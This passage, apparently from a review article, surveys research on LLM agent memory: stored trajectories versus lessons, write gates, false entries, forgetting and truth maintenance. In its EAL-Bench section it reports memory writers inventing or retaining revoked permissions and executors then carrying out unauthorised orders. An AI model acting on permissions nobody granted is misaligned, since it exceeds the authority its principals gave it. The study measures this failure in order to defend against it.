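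Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Warnings have an average of 0.65 and appear in two of ten similar tasks. With $c$ at 0.5, their score is 0.65 + 0.54, or 1.19. Extracting actions has an average of 0.10 over four tasks and scores 0.48. The agent therefore chooses warnings and looks at three failures. It had tried to heat a tomato it was not holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain sight. It writes a rule against each mistake, heats the egg and then discards the rules.

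The researchers compared this agent with three others in nine settings, made up of three models and three benchmarks. After ten rounds of training tasks, the average success rates on new tasks were:

| What the agent stores | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| Trajectories, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |

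Adding stored lessons to the trajectories made the agent worse on average and in seven of the nine settings. The exceptions were WebShop and ScienceWorld, both with Gemma-4-31B. Anti-Persistence beat the trajectory-only agent in all nine settings, so writing lessons was evidently useful. Anti-Persistence also made the fewest model calls on average, because the agent often skipped the lesson or finished the task sooner.

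A second comparison better isolates the effect of storing lessons. Two versions of the agent wrote lessons for the current task, but only one kept them for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Lessons discarded | Lessons stored |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

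Discarding the lessons gave better results every time, by 28 points in one case. Storing them hurt the weaker model much more, perhaps because it wrote worse lessons or followed them less critically. The test is somewhat unfair to stored lessons because the agent wrote each one for a particular task, and a correct lesson about eggs may not help with a task about lamps. Stored lessons might have done better if the agent had written them for reuse and stated when they applied.

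### Do wrong lessons lead to more wrong lessons?

Wang and colleagues offer much weaker evidence for error reproduction than they do against storing lessons. In error reproduction, a wrong lesson shapes an agent's later runs, and the agent then draws the same lesson from those runs.

The researchers checked in six settings whether flagged lessons (those the agent did worse with) tended to have flagged ancestors. In most settings they did. The largest difference was with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where the share of flagged lessons was 55 percentage points higher among lessons with a flagged ancestor than among those without one.

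Wang and colleagues list several weaknesses in this audit. If a lesson is flagged only because its tasks were hard, lessons inferred from those tasks may be flagged for the same reason. They give no counts for the two groups and did not check the totals against the underlying logs. Lessons with no flagged ancestor may have ancestors that nobody could classify. The audit is therefore consistent with error reproduction, but it would look much the same if hard tasks repeatedly produced poor results.

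Researchers could test whether an agent reproduces a deleted mistake by planting a wrong lesson, letting the agent complete some tasks, deleting the lesson and having a model write new lessons from those runs. If the mistake appeared in the new lessons more often than in lessons written from runs without the planted one, the agent would have reproduced it.

Wang and colleagues tested the first step, whether a wrong lesson changes what an agent does. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, with one correct and one incorrect rule for each purpose. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23 percent of the tasks without skills, 40 percent with the correct skills and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. Incorrect skills therefore lowered the result by only about one task compared with having no skills. Most of the gap between correct and incorrect skills came from lacking the correct ones. The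 model already failed most of these tasks without skills, so it had little room to do worse.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 screen new lessons on WebShop before the agent stored them. With this write gate, the success rate of the agent that relied on stored lessons rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Lessons that help an agent with nothing else to consult may hinder one that can consult the original runs. The researchers report only overall success rates for both tests, so it is unclear how much of either change is due to chance.

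### Where lessons do better than records

The strongest results in favour of stored lessons come from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which first describes a failure it calls context collapse. An agent using a method named Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrote all its notes after each AppWorld task. At step 60, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no notes.

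Their remedy, called ACE, stores the notes as a list of separate items, so the model never rewrites the whole set. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model works out what went right or wrong in one call and proposes a few new items in another. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. A bad update can still add a false item, but it cannot erase the rest.

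With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average AppWorld score was 42.4 percent without notes, 46.0 percent with worked examples from the training tasks and 59.4 percent with lessons written by ACE. The advantage of lessons depended on good feedback. On a task of labelling financial documents, an agent that updated its notes as it went, without seeing the right answers, scored 67.3 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for the plain model.

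ACE also did less well when other researchers tested it. In the 2026 study of faulty memories, it scored 76 percent on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B when it had correct answers to learn from, ahead of the best result from stored runs (73 percent). With GPT-5-mini it scored 10 percent, below the 14 percent that model scored without memory. During 400 updates with GPT-5.4-mini, its score dropped 50 points from its peak, the largest drop among the seven methods tested. Storing lessons as separate items protects against sudden collapse, but apparently not against a gradual build-up of bad advice.

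In that study, stored runs came first in five of seven combinations of model and benchmark, and a lesson-writing method came first in the other two, both on AppWorld. A model had summarised each stored run to save space, so these tests compared summarising each run once, on its own, with merging many runs into shared lessons. Only the puzzle experiments used the original solutions.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that lessons can work well if they are never rewritten. In their system, WikiTrace, a model reads one past run at a time and writes up to three lessons from it. Each lesson includes advice, the conditions for using it, the source run and that run's outcome. The system never edits, merges or deletes a lesson, even if two conflict. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task and can open the original run behind any of them. It is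 instructed to do so when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 percent without memory, 87.0 percent with the lessons alone, and 90.2 percent when it could also open the runs. Three established methods that write lessons in other ways scored between 80.3 and 81.7 percent.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often an agent failed tasks it could normally do without memory. It failed 6.5 percent of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5 percent with access to the runs. Running the agent again without memory gave a rate of 9.7 percent, so some of these failures are ordinary variation. A model acting as judge examined 355 such failures across all the memory methods. It traced 52 percent to an entry the agent had followed, and judged the entry itself wrong in 20 percent.

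In one case, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a crafting method that another lesson recommended. The agent that had only the lessons believed the wrong one and failed. The agent that could also open the runs saw that the method had worked, and it succeeded. Unlike Clive Wearing, who had evidence about where his diary entries came from but didn't use it, this agent had instructions on when to open the runs.

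The study did not test an agent that had only the runs, so it cannot show how much the lessons added to them. Lee and colleagues also built the store from only about 50 training runs per benchmark and never updated it, so the test could not reveal the kind of slow decline that appeared elsewhere over hundreds of updates.

A lesson can also be judged by how many runs support it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that counts how many times a model has independently derived the same lesson, and keeps the count when it merges entries. The count is useful only if the runs are independent. The invented coding agent had two successful runs under version 2, but they were not independent because the first led it to make the second.

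### Why an agent cannot simply keep everything

The argument for keeping raw records, such as the coding agent's first log, is that a model can use them to write new lessons later but can't reconstruct them from a lesson.

But records are a safe default only if they are correct or labeled with their true outcome. The puzzle experiments used correct solutions, and Wang and colleagues stored the result of every run. In the earlier experiments on health records and driving, an agent did worse when it stored every run unchecked than when it used a small fixed store.

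Records also take up room, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent cannot keep collecting them indefinitely. They also accept that some knowledge becomes usable only after someone combines it. Disk space is cheap, so the tighter limit is how much the agent can usefully read. Wang and colleagues varied the number of past runs their agent retrieved on ALFWorld with Qwen3-Coder-Next. It completed 86.0 percent of tasks with one run, 96.0 percent with five and 91.3 percent with ten. WikiTrace has the same problem with lessons because it puts all of them into the first message. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* adds that weaker models need to receive less.

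An agent with a large archive therefore depends on retrieving the right few records. Short lessons that point to their source records can help, provided the agent uses them to find those records and checks a lesson against its source when something looks wrong.

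## Tests of checks before a memory is written

When the invented coding agent stored "the tests need version 2", it checked only whether the tests passed. A write gate could also use a model to check whether the log supports the note, compare the note with other entries, rerun the task, trace the note to a recorded event, or have a person review it.

A check can accept wrong entries or reject correct ones, and the second mistake is easier to overlook. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) gave three models questions whose answers depended on one stored entry. Compared with a correct entry, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to 99.5 points. The models had no other way to find the answer, but an agent can sometimes look it up again.

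### Where false entries get in

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that separately tests three steps in an agent's use of a memory store: extracting entries from a conversation, updating old entries, and answering questions from the store. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these steps went wrong. The benchmark uses long simulated conversations between 20 users and an assistant, in which the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that the user never confirms. A good memory system should ignore such details.

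The table gives results for four commercial or open-source systems on the shorter version of the benchmark.

| System | Real facts stored | False details stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 5% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 16% | 54% |

Mem0 stored the assistant's false details as often as real facts, and Memobase and Supermemory stored false details more often than real facts. Only MemOS stored real facts more often. The systems differed more in how much they stored than in how well they distinguished true from false.

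When the systems updated their memories, they rarely wrote something wrong, but they missed 37 to 94 percent of the changes they should have made. Chen and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to extraction, because a system cannot update an entry it never stored. Newer versions of these systems may do better, but the results suggest that extraction is the step that most needs a check.

### Asking a model whether the evidence supports an entry

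The simplest check has a model compare its own entry with the source. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model rate how well the source supported a candidate fact on a scale from 0 to 1. The model rated each fact five times, and the system stored the fact if the average was at least 0.7. To test the check, Zhang and Li made half of the candidates false by changing one detail of a true fact, such as the country someone had moved from.

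On short invented texts, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every true fact, and only 1.2 percent of the facts it stored were wrong. It did much worse on real conversations. In one set, it rejected 42 percent of the true facts, and 34 percent of the facts it stored were wrong. These figures imply that it accepted about 30 percent of the false facts. In another set, it rejected only 7 percent of the true facts but accepted about 54 percent of the false ones.

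The test was also easier than real use because Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of each fact in the store, where the gate could look for supporting evidence. An agent about to store a mistake will seldom already have the correct version. Zhang and Li say the gate rejected true facts because the conversations only implied them. But since the correct versions were in the store, the gate may have rejected some of these facts because it failed to retrieve the stored versions.

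Five ratings took about a third of a second per fact. Asking the model ten times instead of once improved the results by at most two percentage points, presumably because a model that misreads the evidence once tends to misread it again.

Liu and Zhao tested gates on entries that memory systems had written themselves, with no planted errors. The earlier conversation supported 313 of the 391 entries but not the other 78. Two models and an adjudicator assigned these labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of a sample. Three models then acted as gates. Each judged the entries first from the passages cited in them, then from a wider search of the conversation, and finally from the wider search with a separate check of each claim and relation in the entry.

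| Model and evidence | Unsupported entries accepted | Supported entries rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B, cited passages | 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B, wider search | 81% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B, wider search and separate checks | 77% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, cited passages | 67% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B, wider search | 77% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, wider search and separate checks | 59% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, cited passages | 83% | 5% |
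| Llama-3.3-70B, wider search | 90% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, wider search and separate checks | 89% | 3% |

A fifth of the candidate entries were unsupported. After any of these gates, 14 to 19 percent of the stored entries would still be unsupported, so the gates did little to reduce that share.

The entries were hard to judge because they often combined true statements into a false one. In one conversation, a user hoped to found a sports academy and separately mentioned having supportive friends. The memory system wrote that the user was actively building the academy with her friends' support. A gate that checks each part of this entry separately finds something similar in the conversation.

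About half of the entries looked unsupported when judged by their citations alone, but the wider search of the earlier conversation found support for 60 percent of those. A gate that checks only the citations will therefore reject many sound entries because the writer cited too little.

Closer checking can also make a model reject supported entries, because each extra question is another chance to judge a true detail false. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four more details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance rate for supported entries fell from 93 to 3 percent and Llama's from 97 to 36 percent. Qwen's hardly changed.

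A check made before a memory is written also doesn't detect errors introduced when the memory is later rewritten. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated consolidation and counted how often a plan or possibility had been recorded as a fact, or the reverse. For Gemma, the share of entries changed in this way rose from 16 percent at extraction to 78 percent after four rounds. The settings changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

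### Comparing an entry with the rest of the store

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM, in which a gate compares each change with a protected set of core facts. It rejects the change if:

$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot$$

Here $\Delta M$ is the proposed change and $M_{\text{core}}$ is the set of core facts. The rest of the formula means that the two together imply a contradiction. SSGM is a design that nobody has tested as a whole. Lam and colleagues list hypotheses for others to test and admit that the gate might reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

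The rule also cannot catch a false entry on a new subject. The coding agent had no earlier entry about the library, so the note "the tests need version 2" would not have contradicted anything. If the note later became a core fact, the gate would reject the correction, much as the majority-vote gate did in the experiment with invented companies.

*Uni-Mem* (2026) has a more modest rule that requires the model to search the store for duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions, and see the results, before it writes anything. This ensures the model has read the related entries, but does not help it decide which of two conflicting entries is right.

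A check can also judge an entry by the reputation of its source. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test of this with 10 correct facts and 40 wrong ones. When all 50 were stored, a model answered 13 percent of questions correctly. When a gate based on reputation admitted all 10 correct facts and two to four wrong ones, the model answered every question correctly. So a gate can let in some wrong entries if a large majority of the stored entries are correct. But reputation only works when correct and wrong entries come from different sources. An agent's own notes all come from the agent, so reputation can't separate the correct ones from the mistakes.

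### Counting independent evidence

Agents often repeat a claim because they copied it from the same source, so repetition doesn't necessarily confirm it. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) compared checks for this problem using 120 candidate entries from 79 recorded runs and reports on their own project. People judged 67 of them safe to store.

Their own gate, GovMem, treats observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event as dependent on each other. It also looks for counterevidence, checks whether the claim fits its stated scope, and sends doubtful cases to a person. They compared it with four alternatives:

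- Repetition accepts claims according to how often they appear.
- Source and scope checks where a claim came from and where it applies.
- GPT-5.5 reads the evidence and decides.
- Review of dependent evidence sends every claim without independent support to a person and applies the source-and-scope check to the rest.

The table converts the published rates into counts.

| Gate | Accepted automatically | Unsafe entries among them | Safe entries among them | Sent to a person |
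|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repetition | 120 | 53 | 67 | 0 |
| Source and scope | 105 | 39 | 66 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 7 | 65 | 45 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 30 | 83 |
| Review of dependent evidence | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 |

The study's main measure is false promotion, the share of automatically accepted entries that were unsafe. It fell from 37.1 percent with the source-and-scope gate to 3.2 percent with GovMem. But GovMem automatically stored only 45 percent of the safe entries and sent 69 percent of all candidates to a person for review. The simpler policy of reviewing all dependent evidence was about as safe, stored almost twice as many safe entries and needed fewer reviews.

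On 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues had set aside during development, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, compared with 0.032 on the full set of 120. GovMem accepted only one unsafe entry in the full set, so the higher rate must come from that same entry being one of only nine accepted from the 35. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.375, so the test provides very little evidence about how the gate would perform on new material.

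Qi and colleagues selected 133 entries for people to review from public runs of two coding agents built by others, SWE-agent and OpenHands. GovMem's dependency check had accepted 72 of them, a stricter automatic check had marked 11 as verified, and 50 were borderline. The reviewers found none that was safe to store automatically. They rejected 114 and marked 19 as needing further review.

Many of the 133 entries had already looked suspicious, so zero out of 133 is not an estimate for ordinary entries. The 11 "verified" entries are more informative because they had seemed to be the best in the pool. Their evidence turned out to be things like routine test output, warnings, file listings and failed edits. The coding agent's note about version 2 had the same kind of support, a test run that passed for another reason.

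Human review is expensive, and reviewers disagree. Before discussion, two reviewers gave the same label to only 59 percent of the 133 entries. Their kappa was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether to reject an entry or review it further, and the reviewers never initially agreed that an entry was safe.

### Rerunning the task

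A gate can also test what an entry does. *SEDM* (2025) describes a system that records enough of each run to replay it, including the input, random seeds and summaries of tool calls. It extracts one candidate entry from the run, replays the task with and without the entry, and compares the results. In the original version, the score also accounts for any extra resources the entry uses.

Replaying the source task favours entries that fit only that task. SEDM's stricter version therefore tests each entry on the most similar tasks from a separate set. This requires at least two runs per task for each entry, which takes far more compute than asking a model to rate the entry. Anchor's screening of lessons, described earlier, takes less because it returns to a single decision.

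These gates measure whether an entry is useful, and a false entry can be useful or harmless. If the coding agent replayed its first task with the note about version 2, it would install version 2, accidentally restore the settings file and pass the tests. Without the note, it might make the same wrong diagnosis and pass again. In SEDM, a tie between the two runs leaves an entry with its starting weight, so the note could still enter memory.

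A rerun would catch the mistake if it tested the claim itself. The agent could keep the restored settings file, reinstall version 3 and run the tests. They would pass, which would show that they do not need version 2 and that the note is wrong. This check would take one more run of the same test suite that misled the agent.

### Tracing a permission to the person who gave it

Some entries, such as a permission to spend money, are true only because somebody said so. An agent can check a permission against a record of who granted what. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well models keep such records when there is no attacker. One model, the writer, updates a memory of current permissions as new messages arrive. Another, the executor, receives that memory and a request, and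 decides whether to act. Hidden software keeps the true list of permissions.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The system can't grant permissions, but the writer adds refreshments to the permission. The executor then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

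Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and financial trading. The writers updated structured records after each batch of messages, without seeing the older messages again. They invented or wrongly kept permission for 26 percent of unauthorised requests in purchasing, 11 percent in cybersecurity and 45.4 percent in finance. In a matched test on 390 trials with these false permissions, the executors carried out 99.0 percent of the requests. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the executors carried out one of the 390.

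The harm can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{false permission, then action}) = P(F) \times P(G \mid F)$$

$P(F)$ is the chance that the memory contains a false permission for the request, and $P(G \mid F)$ is the chance that the executor acts on that permission. Because $P(G \mid F)$ was almost 1, nearly all the protection has to come from lowering $P(F)$. Swapping one executor for the other changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point.

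As in the experiments on rewriting lessons, most of the damage came from repeated updates. When writers composed the same structured records once, from the full history, unauthorised actions followed in less than 2 percent of cases. In purchasing and finance, the usual cause was a message repeating an old permission after the approver had changed it. To measure the effect of such messages, Cerruti and colleagues generated purchasing histories that differed only in these messages. Writers created false authority for 0.5 percent of unauthorised requests when nobody repeated the old permission, 17.5 percent when two messages did, and 13.4 percent when four did.

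They then tested two safeguards that rely on a record of events. The source filter keeps a permission only if every message cited for it came from someone entitled to grant it. With the event log, the writer only extracts what changed in each batch of messages, and ordinary software then works out the current permissions. They also tried telling the writer to record only what an authorised approver had granted, and tried rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches.

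| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Source filter | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Event log | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| Instruction to the writer | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Rebuilding from the full history | 4.9% | 95.2% |

The source filter blocked legitimate work because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. In purchasing, the share of legitimate requests carried out fell from 96 to 13 percent. The event log failed mainly because the writer left out events. When the writer missed a grant, the executor refused legitimate requests, and when it missed a revocation, the old permission stayed active. In finance, only 24 percent of legitimate requests went through.

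Neither of these safeguards helped in cybersecurity, where the usual problem was that the software rejected the writer's update. An authorised officer would replace the whole list of permissions, but the update would be too long or badly formatted, so the old list stayed in force. The source filter didn't catch this because the old permissions had come from the right person. The instruction to the writer raised unauthorised actions from 10.5 to 20.4 percent because the writers then produced more updates that the software rejected.

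Rebuilding was the best option overall, but it required the writers to read 1.2 to 3 times as much text, and its benefit depended on timing. In one small comparison, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came at the end. It was 48 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, no better than never rebuilding, because the misleading messages arrived in the batches those updates processed.

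Lam and colleagues offer a related theorem for SSGM, which also corrects its memory periodically from a log that nobody can alter. If each update adds at most $\epsilon$ error, and a correction every $N$ updates leaves only a small fixed remainder, the error stays below roughly $N\epsilon$ however long the agent runs. The theorem is sound, but this limit is of little use when a single update can add a lot of error, and in EAL-Bench two updates were enough to undo the benefit of a rebuild.

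A second model was hardly better than the first at spotting mistakes. In one experiment, each model writing a memory produced eight versions of it, and at least one version was exactly right in 54 percent of cases. The model that wrote the versions picked one that was exactly right 24 percent of the time, and an independent reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so 25 percent of the time.

The writers also misread records of the agent's own actions, which resembles a failure of source memory. In one run, the executor correctly referred an unauthorised $5,700 order for coffee service to a person. The writer then read the log of this referral and created a permission for exactly that order. Over three rounds of requests, the writers created 171 permissions that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 when the log contained neutral notices.

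### What to write beside a claim

A record of where an entry came from can partly replace source memory. An agent that reads "the tests need version 2" cannot tell that the note began as a guess unless the entry records this, just as the patients could not tell their own errors from the correct answers.

*DyadMem* (2026) has written rules for keeping such guesses out altogether. An entry must be something the user stated or confirmed, be about the right subject, be likely to matter later, and be hard to find again in documents or with live tools. Under these rules, a single success or failure never proves that something is stable. Two of the rules would exclude the note about version 2, because the agent inferred it from one success and could look up the library version in the project's files. But the rules would also exclude correct diagnoses, some of which a coding agent needs to remember.

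An alternative is to store the inference with enough information to doubt it. The note might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tests need version 2 of the library. |
| Source | The agent's reading of the log from its first run, with a link to the log |
| Fact or inference | Inference |
| Last check | The tests passed after a reinstallation with version 2. Nobody has tried version 3 since. |
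| Condition for expiry | The tests pass with version 3, or the project's settings or libraries change. |

Software should fill in some of the fields, because an agent that misread the log could easily label its conclusion a fact. The software can record the run, the commands and the test results, and mark anything the agent adds as an inference by default. The agent would then supply only the claim and the condition under which it expires.

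The next table applies each kind of check to the note. These are predictions about an invented case, based on how the checks work.

| Check | Would it catch the note? |
|---|---|
| The same model rereads the log | Perhaps, since the log records the missing file, but the model has already misread it once |
| Another model reads the log | Perhaps, with a somewhat better chance if it does not see the first diagnosis |
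| Comparison with existing entries | No, because there is no earlier entry to contradict |
| Number of successful runs | No, because the second success depended on the first |
| GovMem's test for independent evidence | It would probably send the note to a person, because the runs share a cause |
| Replay with and without the note | Probably not, because the tests can pass either way |
| Tests with version 3 and the settings file in place | Yes |
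| Filter that accepts only claims from people or documents | Yes, but it would also reject correct diagnoses |
| A person | Probably, if they read the log as well as the note |

Only the test with version 3 addresses the claim directly. To propose that test, someone has to think of the alternative explanation. The format can help, because an agent that has to write "nobody has tried version 3 since" has already described the missing test.

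Several designs store the evidence with the claim. Qi and colleagues mention TierMem, a multi-tier memory that can fall back from its summaries to the raw evidence. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common data model that would let different companies' agents store memories in the same form. It is an informational Internet-Draft that describes an untested design.

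A label showing where a memory came from helps only if the agent reading the memory uses it. The structured permissions in EAL-Bench listed the messages they came from, but the executors still acted on almost every false permission. The executors saw only the messages' identifiers and could not open the messages, so this was not a fair test of labels. In WikiTrace, agents that could open the run behind a lesson, and had instructions on when to do so, did better than agents that saw only the lessons. Neither study varied the instructions and the access separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

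The "last check" field would matter a week later, when the coding agent needs a function from version 3 for a new feature. If the agent acts on the field, it can install version 3, run the tests and delete the note within minutes. If it reads only the claim, it will write the same clumsy substitute as before.

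## Tests of forgetting, retraction and repair

An agent can delete its note about version 2 with one command once it knows the note is wrong, whereas an amnesic patient cannot delete a wrong guess. But something first has to identify the mistake, and by then the agent may have relied on the note in other work.

Memory stores use four mechanisms to get rid of bad entries:

- **Decay** removes entries that the agent has not read for a while, or ranks them lower.
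- **Deletion by usefulness** removes entries that the agent has read several times with poor results.
- **Replacement** puts a new entry in the place of an old one that it contradicts.
- **Retraction** withdraws an entry along with everything that depended on it.

### Deleting entries that go unread or do not help

Xiong and colleagues tested decay and deletion by usefulness on their three agents for health records, driving and network traffic. Some systems use a forgetting curve modelled on human memory, but this experiment used a simple threshold. If $f_i(t)$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$ by task $t$, and $t'$ is the time of the previous check, the agent deletes the record when:

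$$f_i(t) - f_i(t') \le \alpha$$

The health-record agent checked its memory every 200 tasks with $\alpha = 0$, so it deleted every record it had not read since the last check. The other two agents checked every 300 tasks and also deleted records they had read only once.

The usefulness rule applies once the agent has retrieved a record at least five times. It deletes the record when:

$$\bar{u}_i \le \beta$$

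Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the agent's average score on the tasks for which it retrieved the record. With true answers for health records, $\beta$ was 0.7, so a record retrieved for ten tasks was deleted if the agent succeeded at seven or fewer of them.

A third policy combined the two rules. According to the paper's formula, this policy would delete a record only if both rules applied. But it left fewer records in memory than either rule alone, so the agents probably deleted a record if either rule applied.

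Each agent used the same judge to admit records and to score them later. The table gives the percentage of tasks it got right.

| Judge | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True answers | None | 38.89 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| True answers | Disuse | 39.04 | 50.94 | 61.83 |
| True answers | Usefulness | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |
| True answers | Both | 42.88 | 49.81 | 63.50 |
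| Model | None | 31.35 | 37.04 | 60.67 |
| Model | Disuse | 30.30 | 36.39 | 59.58 |
| Model | Usefulness | 32.04 | 34.02 | 53.08 |
| Model | Both | 29.52 | 35.63 | 53.83 |

Deleting memories that had gone unused shrank the stores by 60 to 85 percent but changed accuracy by less than two points, so it did little about errors.

The effect of deleting less useful memories depended on how usefulness was judged. When it was judged using the true answers, deletion raised accuracy on health records from 38.89 to 42.65 percent, or about 90 more correct answers. When a model was the judge, deletion lowered accuracy on network traffic from 60.67 to 53.08 percent, or about 90 fewer correct answers.

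Removing mistakes probably did not cause the gains with true answers, because the write gate had already kept most mistakes out. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records tended to be poor examples, with tasks that resembled the current one but solutions that did not carry over to it. The experiment therefore shows that deleting some correct records can help, but it does not show how well the rule finds wrong ones.

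A poor judge does harm both when the agent stores records and when it deletes them. The judge first admits wrong records to the store, then scores the tasks for which the agent read them. Because agents tend to repeat what they read, the judge is likely to approve much the same mistake again, so the wrong record keeps a good score. The agent can also delete a correct record because the judge scored the answers it led to wrongly. In the network-traffic test, the store ended slightly larger with this deletion than without it (1,115 records against 1,083), so the fall in accuracy must have come from which records the agent kept, not from having fewer of them.

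### Why an unread entry is not the same as a wrong one

Suppose the coding agent's store gives each entry a strength that halves every 30 days after the last reading:

$$s = 2^{-d/30}$$

Here $d$ is the number of days since then, and the store deletes entries whose strength is below 0.2. The next table compares this rule with the usefulness rule above, using invented entries and a threshold of 0.7.

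| Entry | Days since last read | Strength | Successful sessions after reading it | Decay | Usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| "The tests need version 2" (false) | 1 | 0.98 | 45 of 50 | Keeps | Keeps |
| "The nightly job starts at 2 a.m." (false) | 120 | 0.06 | 1 of 1 | Deletes | Keeps |
| "Renew the test certificate in January" (true) | 180 | 0.02 | 1 of 1 | Deletes | Keeps |
| Log of the first run (accurate) | 90 | 0.13 | None | Deletes | Keeps |

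Decay removes a false entry that nobody was using, but it also removes a true one that the agent will need in January. As before, it keeps the note about version 2 and deletes the log that could disprove it. The usefulness rule also keeps the note, because the tests usually pass whether or not the note is true.

An agent can also stop retrieving an old entry that is still stored, because other entries outrank it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this functional forgetting. It has the same weakness as decay, because a low-ranked entry is not necessarily wrong.

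### Replacing an entry that something contradicts

Replacement at least responds to evidence against an entry, but it works only if the memory system detects the contradiction. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested this with long lists of invented facts in which later facts replaced earlier ones without notice. With Mem0, which is designed to overwrite old values, the model gave outdated answers to 44 percent of questions about changed facts in the shortest list and 59 percent in the longest. In a related test, Mem0 carried out only 8.6 percent of the updates it received, so it probably failed mainly because it seldom replaced anything.

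Their own system, P-Mem, treats each new value as current and keeps the old one with a link to its replacement. It gave outdated answers to about 5 percent of the questions. A plain list of facts numbered in order of arrival did almost as well, at about 6 percent. The links helped more with questions that combined several facts. On the shortest list, P-Mem answered 41 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 14 percent for the numbered list.

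A store can also wrongly treat new information as a correction when it only adds to what is already stored. When P-Mem removed earlier statements that seemed to conflict with later ones, outdated answers to questions about changed facts fell from 23.6 to 10.9 percent. But across all 500 questions in the benchmark, accuracy fell from 52.6 to 45.6 percent. To work out how many films someone has watched, for example, a model needs all of their statements, not just the latest.

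Replacing old claims also relies on the newest claim being right, which Clive Wearing assumed when he crossed out his earlier diary entries. Qin and Lu tested what happens when the newest claim is wrong. The store first recorded an object's location, then received a false report that the object had moved. A later message retracted the report without repeating the original location. P-Mem recovered the right location in every case when it kept replaced values, and in none when it deleted them. Another system, Graphiti, still held the right location every time but never recovered it, because it had no operation for making an old value current again.

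These tests used a model with only 4 billion parameters. A larger model might notice more contradictions, but it could not recover a deleted location that appeared nowhere else.

### Truth maintenance

The fourth mechanism, retraction, comes from the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. The system records why another program holds each belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that each statement is either IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted), and that justifications record which statements support which others. When an assumption is withdrawn, the system also retracts the beliefs that relied on it. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible.

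Johan de Kleer's version, from 1986, stores, for each statement, every set of assumptions that would support it. *Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management* (2013) calls this collection the statement's label. If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system removes that set, and every larger set containing it, from all labels.

In the running example, let $A$ be the agent's assumption that the version notice explained the failed tests. Suppose the project's maintainers had also decided to stay on version 2 until June, and call that $E$. The labels would be:

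$$L(\text{tests need version 2}) = \{\{A\}\}$$

$$L(\text{do not upgrade}) = \{\{A\}, \{E\}\}$$

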